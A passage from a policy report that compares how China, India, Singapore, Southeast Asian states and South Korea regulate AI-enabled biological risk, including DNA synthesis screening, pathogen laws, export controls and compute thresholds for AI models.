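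Zhang found that companies used different software and different standards for what to check. Some updated their hazard databases only once a year. Screening did not happen in real time, although a typical order took only about a day to make. Companies also had too few experts to judge difficult cases and relied too heavily on the customer's identity. They screened foreign orders more strictly than domestic ones, perhaps because foreign governments and buyers ask them to.

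This last finding suggests that a Chinese company's membership of an international scheme does not show how it treats every customer. It also complicates the argument in ChinaTalk's article that China is well placed to introduce screening because the hardest part is verifying customers, and the Chinese state already has identity checks on most of its population. Chinese suppliers already rely on identity, so better identity checks would improve the stronger half of the process and leave the technical half unchanged.

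The industry's main objection to mandatory screening is cost. Zhang reports very low profit margins and worry about the economic effects of a mandate. ChinaTalk replies that screening software already exists, that AI is making customer checks cheaper, and that a mandate would protect careful companies from rivals that undercut them by skipping checks. It cites a British estimate that each pound spent on screening avoids £3.50 in losses. That is a good reason for a government to want screening, but suppliers would be paying for savings that go to society as a whole. A small company with thin margins would still need a subsidy or confidence that its competitors were paying too.

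A screening mandate would probably not need new legislation. Wang Leifan and colleagues argue that screening would help companies carry out duties they already have under the Biosecurity Law, such as identifying risks and making sensitive materials traceable. ChinaTalk suggests Article 63, on monitoring, as another legal basis. Both look plausible, since a company that makes DNA to order is "synthesizing" much more literally than a software developer is. A mandate would still need a ministry willing to specify which orders companies must check and what happens if they don't.

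Wang Leifan and colleagues want China to build its own screening system rather than adopt a foreign one, partly for political reasons. Under American guidance, suppliers should check customers against US export control lists, so software built on that guidance could apply American trade restrictions to a Chinese laboratory buying DNA. Wang and colleagues are also unsure whether order records count as "important data", which a company may not send abroad without a security assessment. They would give local screening priority and let customers complain about a platform's decisions. A Chinese system would need its own hazard database, algorithms and technical standards. The Tianjin centre is working on both technical solutions and policy.

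These concerns are reasonable, but with a separate system, the two databases may flag different orders, and a supplier that sells in both markets may have to run both. Foreign organisations have tried to make a common system easier to accept. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a Swiss non-profit, gives suppliers free screening software and has worked with Chinese companies and experts.

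A search found no Chinese draft rule or standard on screening. Internationally, ISO (2026) registered a preliminary project on 17 June 2026 for a third part of its DNA synthesis standard, which would cover screening. The project's stated scope is guidance and recommended approaches, so even a finished standard would not by itself bind Chinese suppliers.

### The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines

China's best-known contribution to international biosecurity is the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists, a set of principles. They began in the mid-2010s, when China proposed that the members of the Biological Weapons Convention develop a model code of conduct for biologists, and Pakistan joined the proposal. Tianjin University later developed the idea into the guidelines with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a worldwide network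 of science academies that endorsed them in 2021.

The guidelines contain ten principles that institutions can adapt for their own codes. They cover ethics, compliance with the law, training, the management of research risks, publication and international cooperation. Under the guidelines, scientists should consider misuse at every stage of a project, and journals should weigh the benefits of publishing a result against the harm it could do. These principles suit computational work better than the Biosecurity Law does, because a design or a set of model weights is a research output even if nobody has made anything in a laboratory.

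They have no legal force, and they leave the difficult judgments to researchers. A team about to release a design tool would learn from them that it should consider misuse, but not how dangerous a tool has to be before the team should withhold it.

### Gaps in coordination and dual-use oversight

The Asia Centre's report finds that the Biosecurity Law has improved cooperation between ministries but has not made it routine. Health, science and agriculture officials each regulate their own part of biology in normal times but have to act together in an emergency. To do so, they need shared procedures and databases that can exchange information. Their responsibilities can overlap, for example in dual-use research. The report recommends joint working groups and common technical standards.

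On dual-use research, the report says China needs to update its risk classes as technology changes and strengthen ethics review across academic, government and private laboratories. It lists gene synthesis and AI-driven laboratory automation among the technologies putting pressure on the present rules. It also calls for better cybersecurity for biological data and automated equipment. Much of the practical guidance on dual-use research still comes from the older pathogen rules, with their four groups and list of microbes.

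Wang Leifan and colleagues explain why lists are a weak point. A list works when an organism's species determines how dangerous it is, but synthesis can produce an equally harmful gene or microbe that belongs to no listed species. Sequence screening would help, but only if its database covered dangerous functions as well as known organisms.

Jiuling Li, who wrote the report, is a fellow of the centre and is based in China. She writes that the report does not evaluate political decision-making, and she describes the problems as "natural areas for ongoing refinement" rather than shortcomings. The gaps may be larger than this mild wording suggests. She worked from published laws and literature, so the report is better evidence of what the system is meant to do than of how well inspectors enforce it.

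Her ranking of how Chinese institutions see different risks may explain the missing rules better than the list of gaps does. Infectious disease and misinformation rank high, and laboratory accidents moderate to high. Deliberate misuse ranks last, at low to moderate, with a limited institutional response and little emphasis in national strategy. Officials who see biological danger mainly as outbreaks and accidents have good reason to focus on hospitals, disease surveillance and laboratory safety before asking DNA suppliers to investigate their customers.

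## Why has India relied on existing law, and what does that law miss?

India's government decided in 2025 that it did not need a separate AI law for now, because existing laws could deal with many of the harms it had in mind, which were mainly deepfakes, misuse of personal data and discrimination. India also has laws on dangerous microbes and biological weapons, but they mostly apply once somebody handles an organism, builds a weapon or ships something abroad. They barely cover design work on a computer, and a search found no Indian rule that expressly requires DNA suppliers to screen orders.

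### The AI guidelines

A committee appointed by the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) concluded in the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) that "a separate law to regulate AI is not needed" at this stage. The guidelines, published on 5 November, have no legal force. The committee wants regulators to govern the uses of AI in their own sectors rather than the underlying technology. One of the guidelines' seven principles, "Innovation over Restraint", puts responsible innovation ahead of caution when other things are equal. S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, said at the launch that the government had deliberately avoided prescriptive regulation and would strengthen existing laws instead, according to Mondaq's *MeitY releases India AI Governance Guidelines with deliberate focus on enabling innovation*.

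The committee also had practical reasons. Indian regulators have limited capacity, no single agency oversees emerging technologies, and the country's AI industry is young. The committee proposed starting with voluntary measures, making some of them mandatory as the industry matures, and adopting new laws in the long term if new risks call for them.

Existing law works reasonably well for deepfakes, because impersonating someone to cheat a victim is a crime whatever software is used. It fits biological misuse less well. The committee sorts AI risks into six classes: malicious use, bias, lack of transparency, systemic risk, loss of control and national security. Its examples under national security are disinformation, cyberattacks and lethal autonomous weapons. It does not mention pathogens, toxins or CBRN weapons in any of the six classes, and it mentions biotechnology only when comparing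 AI with other dual-use technologies, such as nuclear energy and electricity. The examples are illustrative, so an official could still put biological misuse under malicious use or national security.

The committee's standard of evidence is a bigger problem. It wants India to base its risk framework on "empirical evidence of harm", drawn from a national database of AI incidents. It also tells regulators to prioritize harm that is "real and present" or threatens life. Deepfakes produce plenty of this evidence, and the government has acted on them. India's first binding AI-specific duties, in force since 20 February 2026, require online intermediaries to deal with synthetic media, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in India*. But there might be no series of small biological incidents before the first serious attack, in which case the database would be of little use until it was too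 late.

The committee did ask for a review of one older biomedical law that AI could undermine. India bans tests that reveal the sex of a foetus, to prevent sex-selective abortion, but a model that reads medical scans could reveal it anyway. The same reasoning would justify a review of the rules on hazardous microbes, but the committee left those rules and the 2005 law on weapons of mass destruction off its list of laws relevant to AI.

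The committee also gave biology little representation in the institutions it proposed. An AI Governance Group, chaired by the government's principal scientific adviser, would coordinate policy across ministries. The suggested members include the home and foreign ministries and the Indian Council of Medical Research, but not the Department of Biotechnology, which writes most of India's laboratory guidelines. The committee called the list illustrative, so the government could add the department without changing any law.

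The government's existing AI Safety Institute is meant to test AI systems, draft standards and advise regulators and companies. It cannot enforce anything, because the committee left enforcement to the sector regulators. The central bank is clearly the regulator for a bank's lending model, but no regulator is obviously responsible for a protein design model. The institute could test models for biological uplift, though the guidelines do not specifically assign it that task.

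In December 2025 Jitin Prasada, a junior minister, told the upper house of parliament that the guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI (Lokmat Times, *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI*, 2025). That may be the government's intention, but the guidelines give nobody the power to stop a deployment. However, the government offers developers more than 38,000 graphics processors at subsidised rates and is backing four start-ups building Indian models. It could make biological testing a condition of that support without waiting for a statute.

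### Laws on organisms, weapons and exports

India's biological laws are older than its AI policy, and several of them are binding, unlike the AI guidelines. None was written with AI in mind, so how far they apply to AI depends on their general wording.

| Instrument | AI-designed sequence | Design tool | DNA order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 rules on microorganisms | Covered once it is in a cell or organism | Not covered | Not clearly covered |
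| Department of Biotechnology guidelines | Covered once relevant laboratory work begins | No specific guideline found | No screening guideline found |
| 2005 weapons of mass destruction act | Covered if someone makes a weapon from it or knowingly exports it for one | Knowing export only; public tools appear exempt | Covered only if the supplier knows of a weapons purpose |
| Export controls | Possibly covered if it comes from a listed pathogen | Uncertain | Exports only |

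The 1989 rules, made under the Environment (Protection) Act of 1986, govern the manufacture, use, import, export and storage of hazardous microorganisms and of genetically engineered organisms or cells. Their definition of genetic engineering centres on inserting heritable material into a cell or organism. The rules therefore treat an AI-designed gene like any other gene, which is a strength because lawmakers do not have to amend them for every new design method. But they take effect late, because a scientist can design a sequence, share the file and order the DNA before doing anything that clearly counts as genetic engineering.

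The Department of Biotechnology provides more detailed guidance. Its *Rules, Acts & Guidelines* page includes 2017 guidelines on recombinant DNA research and containment, a 2021 list that sorts infectious microbes into risk groups, and 2024 guidelines for certifying high-containment laboratories. No title on the page mentions AI tools or screening DNA orders. Like China's pathogen lists, the risk-group list may miss a newly designed sequence.

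India's weapons of mass destruction act of 2005 makes it a crime to make or possess a biological weapon. It also bans exporting technology that the exporter knows is intended for use in one. The act's definition of technology includes information embodied in software, so a design file or a privately held design tool could qualify. But it excludes information in the public domain, which would seem to include open-weight models. The knowledge requirement also limits the act's use against careless suppliers. A DNA supplier that doesn't check what its customers want the DNA for is unlikely to know of a weapons purpose, so the act gives it no reason to ask.

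Export controls can apply even without bad intent. Exporters need a licence for items on India's list of special chemicals, organisms, materials, equipment and technologies (SCOMET). India also belongs to the Australia Group, whose members coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. The group's common lists cover some genetic material as well as whole organisms, so an Indian company may need a licence to send DNA from a listed pathogen abroad, though it would not need an export licence to fill an order within India.

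The Hindustan Times questions whether India's requirements for checking DNA orders and buyers are specific enough to audit. Work on more detailed requirements is at an early stage. IndiaBioscience reports that in February 2026 the Indian Institute of Science and the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, an American non-profit, brought officials, scientists and companies together in Bengaluru to discuss who should decide which DNA sequences to ban.

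### The four-domain framework

*Navigating AI Bio-risk Frontier* (Sarawagi and Namdeo, 2026) is the most detailed Indian attempt to match existing rules to AI-enabled biological risk. Sarawagi and Namdeo, researchers at the Indian Institute of Science, divide the subject into four domains: biological design tools, language models used in dual-use research, false information during an outbreak, and cyberattacks on biological data and laboratories.

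They worry that people with little training can now use design tools, while institutions have not expanded their oversight to match. With language models, they worry more about an enthusiast at home than about a terrorist. A model trained on a mixture of sound research and speculation can give a wrong answer that sounds certain, and an amateur who follows it could cause an accident.

The other two domains, disinformation and cyberattacks, cover ways to make an outbreak worse or cause a release. Faked images and text could turn people against health authorities and slow the response to an epidemic. An intruder could steal genomic data, alter the instructions to a laboratory instrument or sabotage a high-containment facility. Neither would help anyone design a pathogen, but MeitY's committee already names both as national security risks, so officials could begin work on half of the framework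 without first accepting that AI might help someone make a weapon.

Sarawagi and Namdeo find three existing instruments useful but too narrow. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 protects people's health and genomic data, but it does not cover design tools, automated laboratories or dual-use research. The medical research council's 2023 ethics guidelines for AI require humans to make important clinical decisions, but they barely apply outside healthcare. Sarawagi and Namdeo are more hopeful about India's AI governance guidelines. They note that the committee behind them describes AI as a dual-use technology relevant to national security, and they suggest adding biosecurity experts to the technical panel that will advise the AI Governance Group.

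They do not assess the 1989 rules or the 2005 act. This omission matters because those are the binding laws closest to the problem, and amending them might be easier than extending a data protection statute to cover it.

For safeguards, they ask India to:

- encourage DNA suppliers to screen sequences and customers, with similar checks on makers of proteins and small molecules;
- set cybersecurity baselines for automated laboratories and cloud-based biology software;
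- require language models used in bioscience to show where their information comes from, and hold developers accountable for them;
- set up rapid response teams against false information about CBRN threats;
- build a national capacity to test AI models and tools for biosecurity threats.

The last of these would give the AI Safety Institute a clear role in biosecurity. Source labels would help an honest amateur spot a bad protocol, but would do little to stop someone who means harm and could even help that person find reliable instructions. Sarawagi and Namdeo call for enforceable controls, yet on DNA screening they ask the government only to encourage suppliers, which would leave the least careful ones free to keep selling without screening.

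### One authority or many?

In a session at India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Advancing Scientific AI with Safety Ethics and Responsibility* (2026), Namdeo also argued that oversight would not work if a single authority in Delhi tried to do everything. He wanted institutions to give more power to the biosafety officers and information security staff they already have.

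He argues that older controls, which relied on inspecting laboratories and tracking materials, are less suited to AI because part of the risk now arises at the design stage, where occasional inspections will miss it. Indian institutes also vary widely, with some excellent and others short of money and staff. If the government imports a safety system from a richer country, he warned, weaker institutes may follow the procedures without becoming safer. He would have each institution set up a review panel trained in both AI and biosafety, and would add AI checks to grant reviews. Tools trained on virus data would get closer scrutiny than those trained on data from harmless animals.

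India can build on its 1989 rules, which already require institutions that do genetic engineering to have a biosafety committee. A local committee can learn of a project while it is still being planned, long before a ministry would.

The main objection to local oversight is that it will be weakest in the institutions that most need it, if expertise and attitudes to compliance vary as much as Namdeo says. He also said that most scientists do not know that what they type into a chatbot or get from a design tool could be harmful. A panel of those scientists would need a lot of training before it could judge a design tool, and its members might be reluctant to delay a colleague's grant. Hobbyists and small companies, which Namdeo also mentioned, may have no panel at all.

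Some jobs are also hard to divide among institutions. Testing an advanced model requires scarce specialists and sensitive information about hazards, so it makes little sense for hundreds of universities to repeat it. A DNA supplier serves customers at many institutions and needs one set of rules. Only a body that can see requests from across the country would notice similar suspicious ones at several institutes. *A Framework for Effective Risk Assessment of AI-Biotechnology Convergence* (Ramakrishnan, 2024) recommends a coordinated strategy. StudyIQ, a company that coaches candidates for India's civil service exams, lists a National Biosecurity Authority first among its suggested reforms. India's record gives some support to the case for national coordination. *Biological Risks in India* (Sharma), a Carnegie study written during the COVID-19 pandemic, found weak coordination between central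 and state health authorities.

The two positions are closer than they first appear, because Namdeo wants local officers to report incidents to leaders in the capital, who would keep an overview. They still differ on who can stop a project. A sensible split would be for local panels to review individual projects and for a national body to test models, set minimum standards and take over cases that a panel could not judge. A ministry would still have to pay for the panels' training and check their work.

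### Selling compliance to other countries

The Hindustan Times makes an economic case for better rules. The government values India's bioeconomy, the part of the economy based on biology, at $195.3 billion in 2025 and wants it to reach $300 billion in 2030, which would require about 9% growth a year. Indian drug makers already know how to satisfy strict foreign inspectors. The newspaper suggests that India use this experience to offer an affordable biosecurity service to laboratories at home and across the developing world, much as it built cheap public systems for digital identity and payments.

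Good screening software is already free, so the service would mostly sell labour and trust. A small supplier still has to connect the software to its ordering system, investigate flagged orders, protect customers' secrets and keep records that an auditor can read. An Indian service could spread the cost of that work across many small companies.

Many DNA providers could be customers for help with screening. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known providers have screening that outsiders can identify. Many providers in poorer countries are not required to screen, often because their governments have not yet considered the issue. But a provider that does not have to screen has little reason to pay for help with it. The first buyers would more likely be companies that want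 to sell to countries with screening rules. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects American conditions on market access to spread screening abroad in this way.

Foreign acceptance is therefore the hardest requirement. A domestic payment system needs only its own country's regulator to accept it, as the Hindustan Times points out, while a safety assessment is of little use unless buyers and regulators abroad recognise it. An Indian certificate would not help a supplier in Nairobi sell to an American university if American authorities ignored it.

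For that recognition, the newspaper calls for assessments that expire and screening tools that assessors retest as methods change. Buyers should be able to check a supplier's status instantly without seeing sensitive data. The agency that helps suppliers should not also grade them. Suppliers would need published review times and a way to appeal when the system wrongly holds up an order. The rules should also make near misses easy to report and penalize hiding them.

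The newspaper recommends first requiring government-funded researchers in India to buy DNA only from suppliers that meet a published standard. This would give the service its first customers and a record to show foreign regulators. The newspaper also says India should propose a common minimum standard, help for poorer countries and mutual recognition of assessments at the Biological Weapons Convention's 2027 review conference. Indian negotiators will have little leverage there if India's own suppliers still have no clear duty to screen.

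## What have Singapore and its Southeast Asian neighbours put in place?

Singapore has one of the few broad biosecurity laws in Southeast Asia, and people who misuse dangerous microbes there can go to prison for life. But its AI frameworks are voluntary. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines still had only draft biosecurity laws in March 2026, and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) cannot pass one for them.

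### Singapore's Biological Agents and Toxins Act

Singapore wrote its biosafety and biosecurity law after a doctoral student caught SARS in a laboratory in August 2003. Caballero-Anthony, Trajano and colleagues (2026) report in *Emerging Biosecurity Landscape in Southeast Asia* that this case and the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States led legislators to cover both subjects in a single statute. The S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore produced the monograph with the Asia Centre for Health Security.

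Singapore's Biological Agents and Toxins Act, in force since January 2006, governs who may possess, import, transfer or transport biological agents and toxins, and bans any non-peaceful use. Its five schedules sort agents by how dangerous they are and whether they could be turned into weapons. Only laboratories certified at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four levels, may work with the most dangerous agents, such as the anthrax bacterium. Singapore has about ten such laboratories and is building its first at level 4.

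Every operator must have a biosafety committee and a coordinator, who check safety measures before work begins. Operators must also train staff, assess risks and keep an inventory. If a site handles an agent that could be used as a weapon, it becomes a "protected place" under a separate infrastructure law. Nobody may work there without security screening, which can take several months.

These controls are strict, but like most Chinese and Indian rules on pathogens, they apply to materials rather than to designs on a computer. The schedules also may not cover an altered toxin.

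Singapore's Genetic Modification Advisory Committee says researchers should treat work as dual-use research of concern if it could produce a more potent or more transmissible agent, whatever organism they started with. American policy has instead tied its oversight of such research to a list of 15 agents and toxins. The Singaporean approach suits AI-designed biology better because a newly designed virus could get extra scrutiny even though no list includes it.

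However, the committee's guidelines are not binding, and Singapore has no law specifically on genetic modification. Caballero-Anthony and colleagues call the country's oversight of such research "robust" in their regional overview. But in their chapter on Singapore, they say that no regulation provides for oversight of level 2 laboratories, although one of the Act's schedules lists lower-risk agents. Most of these laboratories do clinical testing, but one agency with only a level 2 laboratory is exploring whether synthetic biology could give it a near-organism to run tests on.

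Singapore's export law may offer the easiest way to regulate AI models themselves. The Strategic Goods (Control) Act of 2002 covers technology as well as goods, and the country's control list includes everything on the lists of the Australia Group and three similar arrangements. A minister can add other dual-use technology if there is reason to believe buyers abroad will use it for military purposes. The government could probably list a dangerous design tool this way without a new statute, but this would not cover misuse inside Singapore.

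### Voluntary rules for AI

Singapore's main guidance for AI developers is the Model AI Governance Framework, which the government first published in 2019 and extended to generative AI in 2024. It is voluntary and covers topics such as accountability, testing and incident reporting. The country's AI safety institute, based at Nanyang Technological University, researches and tests AI systems but does not license them.

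The life sciences also rely heavily on voluntary rules. *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (Trajano and Jeselyn, 2025) describes self-regulation as the default for both the biotechnology industry and AI-powered biological tools. Singapore, for example, has a code of conduct for the life sciences that encourages scientists and companies to prevent misuse but does not punish those who fail to.

Some of the security specialists in Singapore whom RSIS interviewed in 2024 expected AI to help detect threats, but one worry was that it could also help terrorists learn faster and speed up the development of biological agents. One interviewee compared this to 3D printing, which has let people make munitions that once seemed beyond them. A new tool can lower a barrier in this way, but a chatbot's user still has to do the laboratory work, whereas a printer produces the object itself. Another expert saw no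 sign that terrorist groups had become more capable of a biological attack.

### How the region ranks the risk

RSIS researchers interviewed biosecurity experts in Cambodia, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam between March 2024 and January 2025. They relied on published material for Brunei, Laos and Myanmar. They also read governments' statements at meetings on the Biological Weapons Convention, then ranked four risks in each country: natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents, biotechnology and dual-use research, and deliberate misuse.

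AI has no ranking of its own, and neither does synthetic biology. The nearest category is biotechnology and dual-use research. Natural outbreaks rank high in all ten countries, while the two categories closest to AI-enabled biological risk mostly rank lower:

| Country | Main biosecurity or biological weapons law, March 2026 | Biotechnology and dual-use research | Deliberate misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
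| Brunei | Biological Weapons Act 1983 | Low | Low |
| Cambodia | 2009 law banning CBRN weapons | Low | Low |
| Indonesia | Draft | High | Low |
| Laos | None | Moderate | Low |
| Malaysia | Draft | Low | Moderate |
| Myanmar | None | Low | Low |
| Philippines | Draft | Moderate | Moderate |
| Singapore | Biological Agents and Toxins Act 2005 | Low | Moderate |
| Thailand | Pathogens and Animal Toxins Act 2015 | No ranking | Low |
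| Vietnam | Third draft of a policy | Moderate | Low |

Caballero-Anthony and colleagues warn that a low ranking may reflect trust in existing controls rather than indifference. That could explain why Singapore, which has a strict laboratory law, ranks dual-use research low. It doesn't explain the same ranking in Cambodia, where experts told the researchers that the security implications of gene editing, synthetic biology and AI were too advanced for the country to address, and so were not a present concern.

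Indonesia is the only country that ranks dual-use research high. Its experts complained that many scientists don't realise their work could be dual-use, and that big drug companies are too secretive to regulate easily. Many institutions have no review committee, and existing committees usually consider only basic safety. In Malaysia, an estimated 30% of public universities have a committee, and a review can take months. Thailand and Vietnam require research institutions to have one.

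As in India, such committees could spot a risky AI project early, but those that have never learned to recognise dual-use laboratory research are unlikely to recognise dual-use model weights.

The experts worry less about the region's best laboratories than about its hospital and diagnostic laboratories, which are more vulnerable to theft because their staff often have little security training. Nine of the ten countries have laboratories at biosafety level 3, and most of these laboratories renew an international certification every year.

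The only recent plot that the monograph describes also did not depend on advanced biology. In 2019 Indonesian police stopped a cell loyal to Islamic State that planned to put abrin, a plant toxin, into explosives. The plot would not have required an order from a DNA supplier. Officials who remember that case may think money is better spent on watching known extremists than on testing AI models. The interviews ended in January 2025, before developers began to warn that their newest models might give real help to novices, so a survey today might produce different rankings.

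The monograph's table lists a third draft of a Vietnamese biosecurity policy, but according to its text there is no public sign that Vietnam is drafting a comprehensive law. Both can be true if the draft is a policy rather than a statute. Laos has no law to carry out the Biological Weapons Convention, but its 2019 biosafety regulations cover cyberbiosecurity, the protection of biological data and equipment from hackers. Most of its richer neighbours have no comparable rules.

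### The missing map of DNA screening

No survey yet shows which Asian governments require DNA suppliers to screen orders, which only encourage them to, and which do neither. The Asia Centre for Health Security is working on one. *The Gene Synthesis Regulatory Landscape in Asia* sets out the centre's plan to commission country case studies, find gaps in the rules and recommend new policies or changes to existing laws. In April 2026 the centre described the study as under way and was still inviting researchers to apply, but it had not published a list of countries or any results.

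The centre is undertaking the study because it has the impression that many Asian countries regulate DNA synthesis less fully than the governments that have adopted screening policies. This is plausible given what is known of China and India, but the study has not yet established it. The case studies will be most useful if they also record what suppliers do in practice, since the Chinese survey found large differences between companies under the same laws.

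*The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (Alexanian and Berman, 2026), co-written by one of the centre's researchers, considers export controls, domestic controls and synthesis screening as ways to apply the treaty to synthetic DNA. The treaty already obliges its members to prevent biological weapons on their territory. A government that accepted screening as part of that duty could justify mandating it without first settling how dangerous AI is.

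### What ASEAN can do

ASEAN has dealt with AI and biosecurity separately. It published a guide to AI governance and ethics in 2024 and a supplement on generative AI in 2025. Both are voluntary guidance for organisations and governments. ASEAN leaders issued a biosecurity declaration in Vientiane on 9 October 2024, in which they called for trained and certified staff and acknowledged that weak controls could lead to the accidental or deliberate release of pathogens. They also mentioned the misuse of data associated with high-risk pathogens. This is the part most relevant to AI, because developers train design tools on such data.

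None of these texts is legally binding. ASEAN's members decide by consensus, and unlike the European Union, the bloc has no parliament that can make law for them. A declaration becomes enforceable only if a member writes it into national law. The members would also struggle to agree on a common rule because their existing controls differ so much. Singapore has a detailed list of controlled agents, while Laos and Myanmar have no comprehensive list and do not require a licence to hold dangerous agents.

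The RSIS researchers therefore want to build on bodies that exist or will soon. *Convergence of Biotechnologies and Artificial Intelligence* (Trajano, Jeselyn and Caballero-Anthony, 2025) proposes regular talks on AI risks within an ASEAN health group that deals with emerging threats and within the ASEAN Biosafety and Biosecurity Network, which members had not yet set up in December 2025. It also recommends self-regulation, shared principles of transparency, and training for countries with less expertise. Trajano and Jeselyn had earlier suggested regional committees on AI and bioethics, which could exchange good practice and monitor threats jointly.

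These proposals could start without waiting for every national parliament to act. But Trajano and colleagues acknowledge that companies, start-ups and universities do powerful research outside government control, and that nobody has settled how to divide responsibility between an AI developer and the scientist using the model. Self-regulation leaves both problems largely to the people it is meant to restrain. A shared principle might persuade a careful university to review a design tool before release, but a start-up in a hurry to release one could ignore it.

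Caballero-Anthony and colleagues propose national or regional rules for the supply chain of sensitive biological materials. Regulators would monitor vendors and track who holds each material. The rules would cover genetic material made through synthetic biology, as well as online sales, which governments regulate less than traditional trade. This comes close to a call for synthesis screening, but the proposal does not specify which orders a vendor should check or refuse. The researchers also warn that heavy reporting duties could discourage useful research.

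Security cooperation is further along. Defence ministries have had a network of chemical, biological and radiological experts since 2019. The EU helped set up a regional secretariat in Manila and spent €33.5 million between 2010 and 2024 on reducing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in the region. The monograph finds that defence officials talk quite openly about biosecurity, while health officials share less. A warning about a suspicious customer ordering DNA might therefore travel faster between defence ministries than between the health ministries that know the laboratories.

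### A suspicious order in Singapore and the Philippines

The laws that the monograph describes in both countries cover agents, weapons and exports rather than orders for DNA. If a customer ordered part of a dangerous virus and could not explain why, a case would probably begin only if the supplier voluntarily screened the order and reported it.

In Singapore, the supplier could go to the health ministry's biosafety branch or to the police. Officials could check whether the customer works at a certified laboratory, whether its biosafety committee knows about the project, and whether the staff have passed security screening. If the customer then made a controlled agent without permission, officials could act on the unlawful possession without having to prove a plan to hurt anyone.

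Their position is weaker while the customer has only DNA, because the schedules list agents and toxins, and a fragment of a viral genome may not count as either. Some regulators want the genetic modification committee's endorsement before they let genetic material into the country, but Caballero-Anthony and colleagues note that this cannot stop a buyer from later using it for something else. They suggest that the authorities may need to make buyers account for how they use the material.

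Philippine officials would have fewer legal powers. A bill to implement the Biological Weapons Convention has been before the country's Congress since 2013 and was still pending in March 2026. The Anti-Terrorism Act of 2020 bans developing, possessing or supplying biological weapons, but only when this is done for a terrorist purpose. Police would have to show that purpose even if the customer had only bought DNA. The ban would not cover a reckless hobbyist or someone with a private grudge. If the supplier were sending the DNA abroad, officials could also use the Strategic Trade Management Act, the country's export control law.

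The Philippines had also not finished its national list of dangerous agents. Without one, a supplier and the police may disagree about whether an order is worrying. The manual of laboratory standards that the health department issued in 2023 does not cover oversight of dual-use research. Universities do not have to set up biosafety committees, and many smaller universities outside the capital have none.

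This last gap matters because Philippine security experts told the researchers that armed groups in Mindanao, in the south, have tried to recruit university science students. A student who ordered DNA through a university would look like a legitimate customer and would probably pass a supplier's identity check. A biosafety committee in Singapore might notice that nobody had approved the project, but a small provincial university in the Philippines may not have such a committee.

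## Do the new AI laws of Japan and South Korea reach biological risk?

South Korea imposes binding safety duties on the AI models trained with the most computing power, but most biological design tools use far too little to be covered. Japan's AI law relies on companies to cooperate and has no penalties. Both countries have separate laws on pathogens and biological weapons, but these apply mainly once someone has a physical biological agent. We searched for a legal duty to screen DNA orders in either country and found none.

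### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026, and the Ministry of Science and ICT administers it. According to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, the Act regulates only "high-impact" AI in sensitive areas of life, "high-performance" AI, and the labelling of generative AI output. General-purpose models that could help someone plan a biological attack would most likely fall under the high-performance rules.

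Those rules depend on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The threshold is 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), according to the law firm Cooley (2026). A company whose model exceeds it may have to manage risks and protect users throughout the system's life, and report to the ministry on how it does so. Article 32, which sets these duties, doesn't single out biology, so a developer could test thoroughly for help with pathogens, or concentrate on other dangers and treat biology briefly.

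Few models were above the threshold when the legislature passed the act. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites an estimate that two publicly available models exceeded it in April 2025, and gives a median forecast of 81 by the end of 2028. If the forecast is roughly right, the act will cover many more general-purpose models without amendment.

The maximum fine under South Korea's AI law is small, at 30 million won (about $20,000). IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists three grounds for a fine: failing to tell users that a service runs on AI, failing to appoint a Korean representative where the law requires one, and disobeying an order from the minister to stop or correct a violation. Poor biological testing is not on the list, so the ministry would first have to find the problem and order the company to fix it, and could fine the company only if it refused. For a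 developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, the order matters much more than the fine.

For now the ministry is also limiting enforcement. It rejected calls to suspend the duties themselves (Yoo 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*), but it promised a grace period of at least a year. During that time it will generally defer investigations and fines, except in cases of serious social harm such as loss of life, according to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency that advises exporters. This is a sensible way to introduce labelling rules, but it is less suited to biological misuse, where an investigation that begins after people have died is too late to serve its main purpose. The grace period runs until at least January 2027, and officials have said they may extend it.

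The high-impact category in South Korea's act does not depend on compute, so a small model can fall under it. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation of the act, lists the areas the category covers. They include drinking water, medical devices, health care services and the safe management of nuclear materials, but not pathogens, toxins or biological design. The government can use a presidential decree to add other areas that significantly affect human life and safety. It could cover dangerous biological design tools this way without new legislation, but it would have to define them by what they do.

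### Would a biological design tool reach the threshold?

ESM3 is a good test case because it is one of the larger biological design tools and its developers published its training compute. A user gives it part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and it fills in the rest. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) gives the training compute as 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and South Korea's threshold is about 93 times that.

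The version that people can download is probably much further below it. ESM3 comes in three sizes, and the smallest, with 1.4 billion parameters, is free for academic research. The paper attaches the figure of 1.07 × 10²⁴ to this small version, but that looks like a mistake. A common rule of thumb, which *C3P* (2026) uses for biological models, estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (the small pieces of data a model learns from). For 1.4 billion parameters and the reported 771 billion tokens, the sum is:

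6 × (1.4 × 10⁹) × (7.71 × 10¹¹) ≈ 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

The published total therefore more likely belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. Either way, ESM3 is well outside the Korean rule. RoseTTAFold, an older open-source tool that predicts protein structures, is smaller still:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | How far below South Korea's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| ESM3, published total | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | About 93 times |
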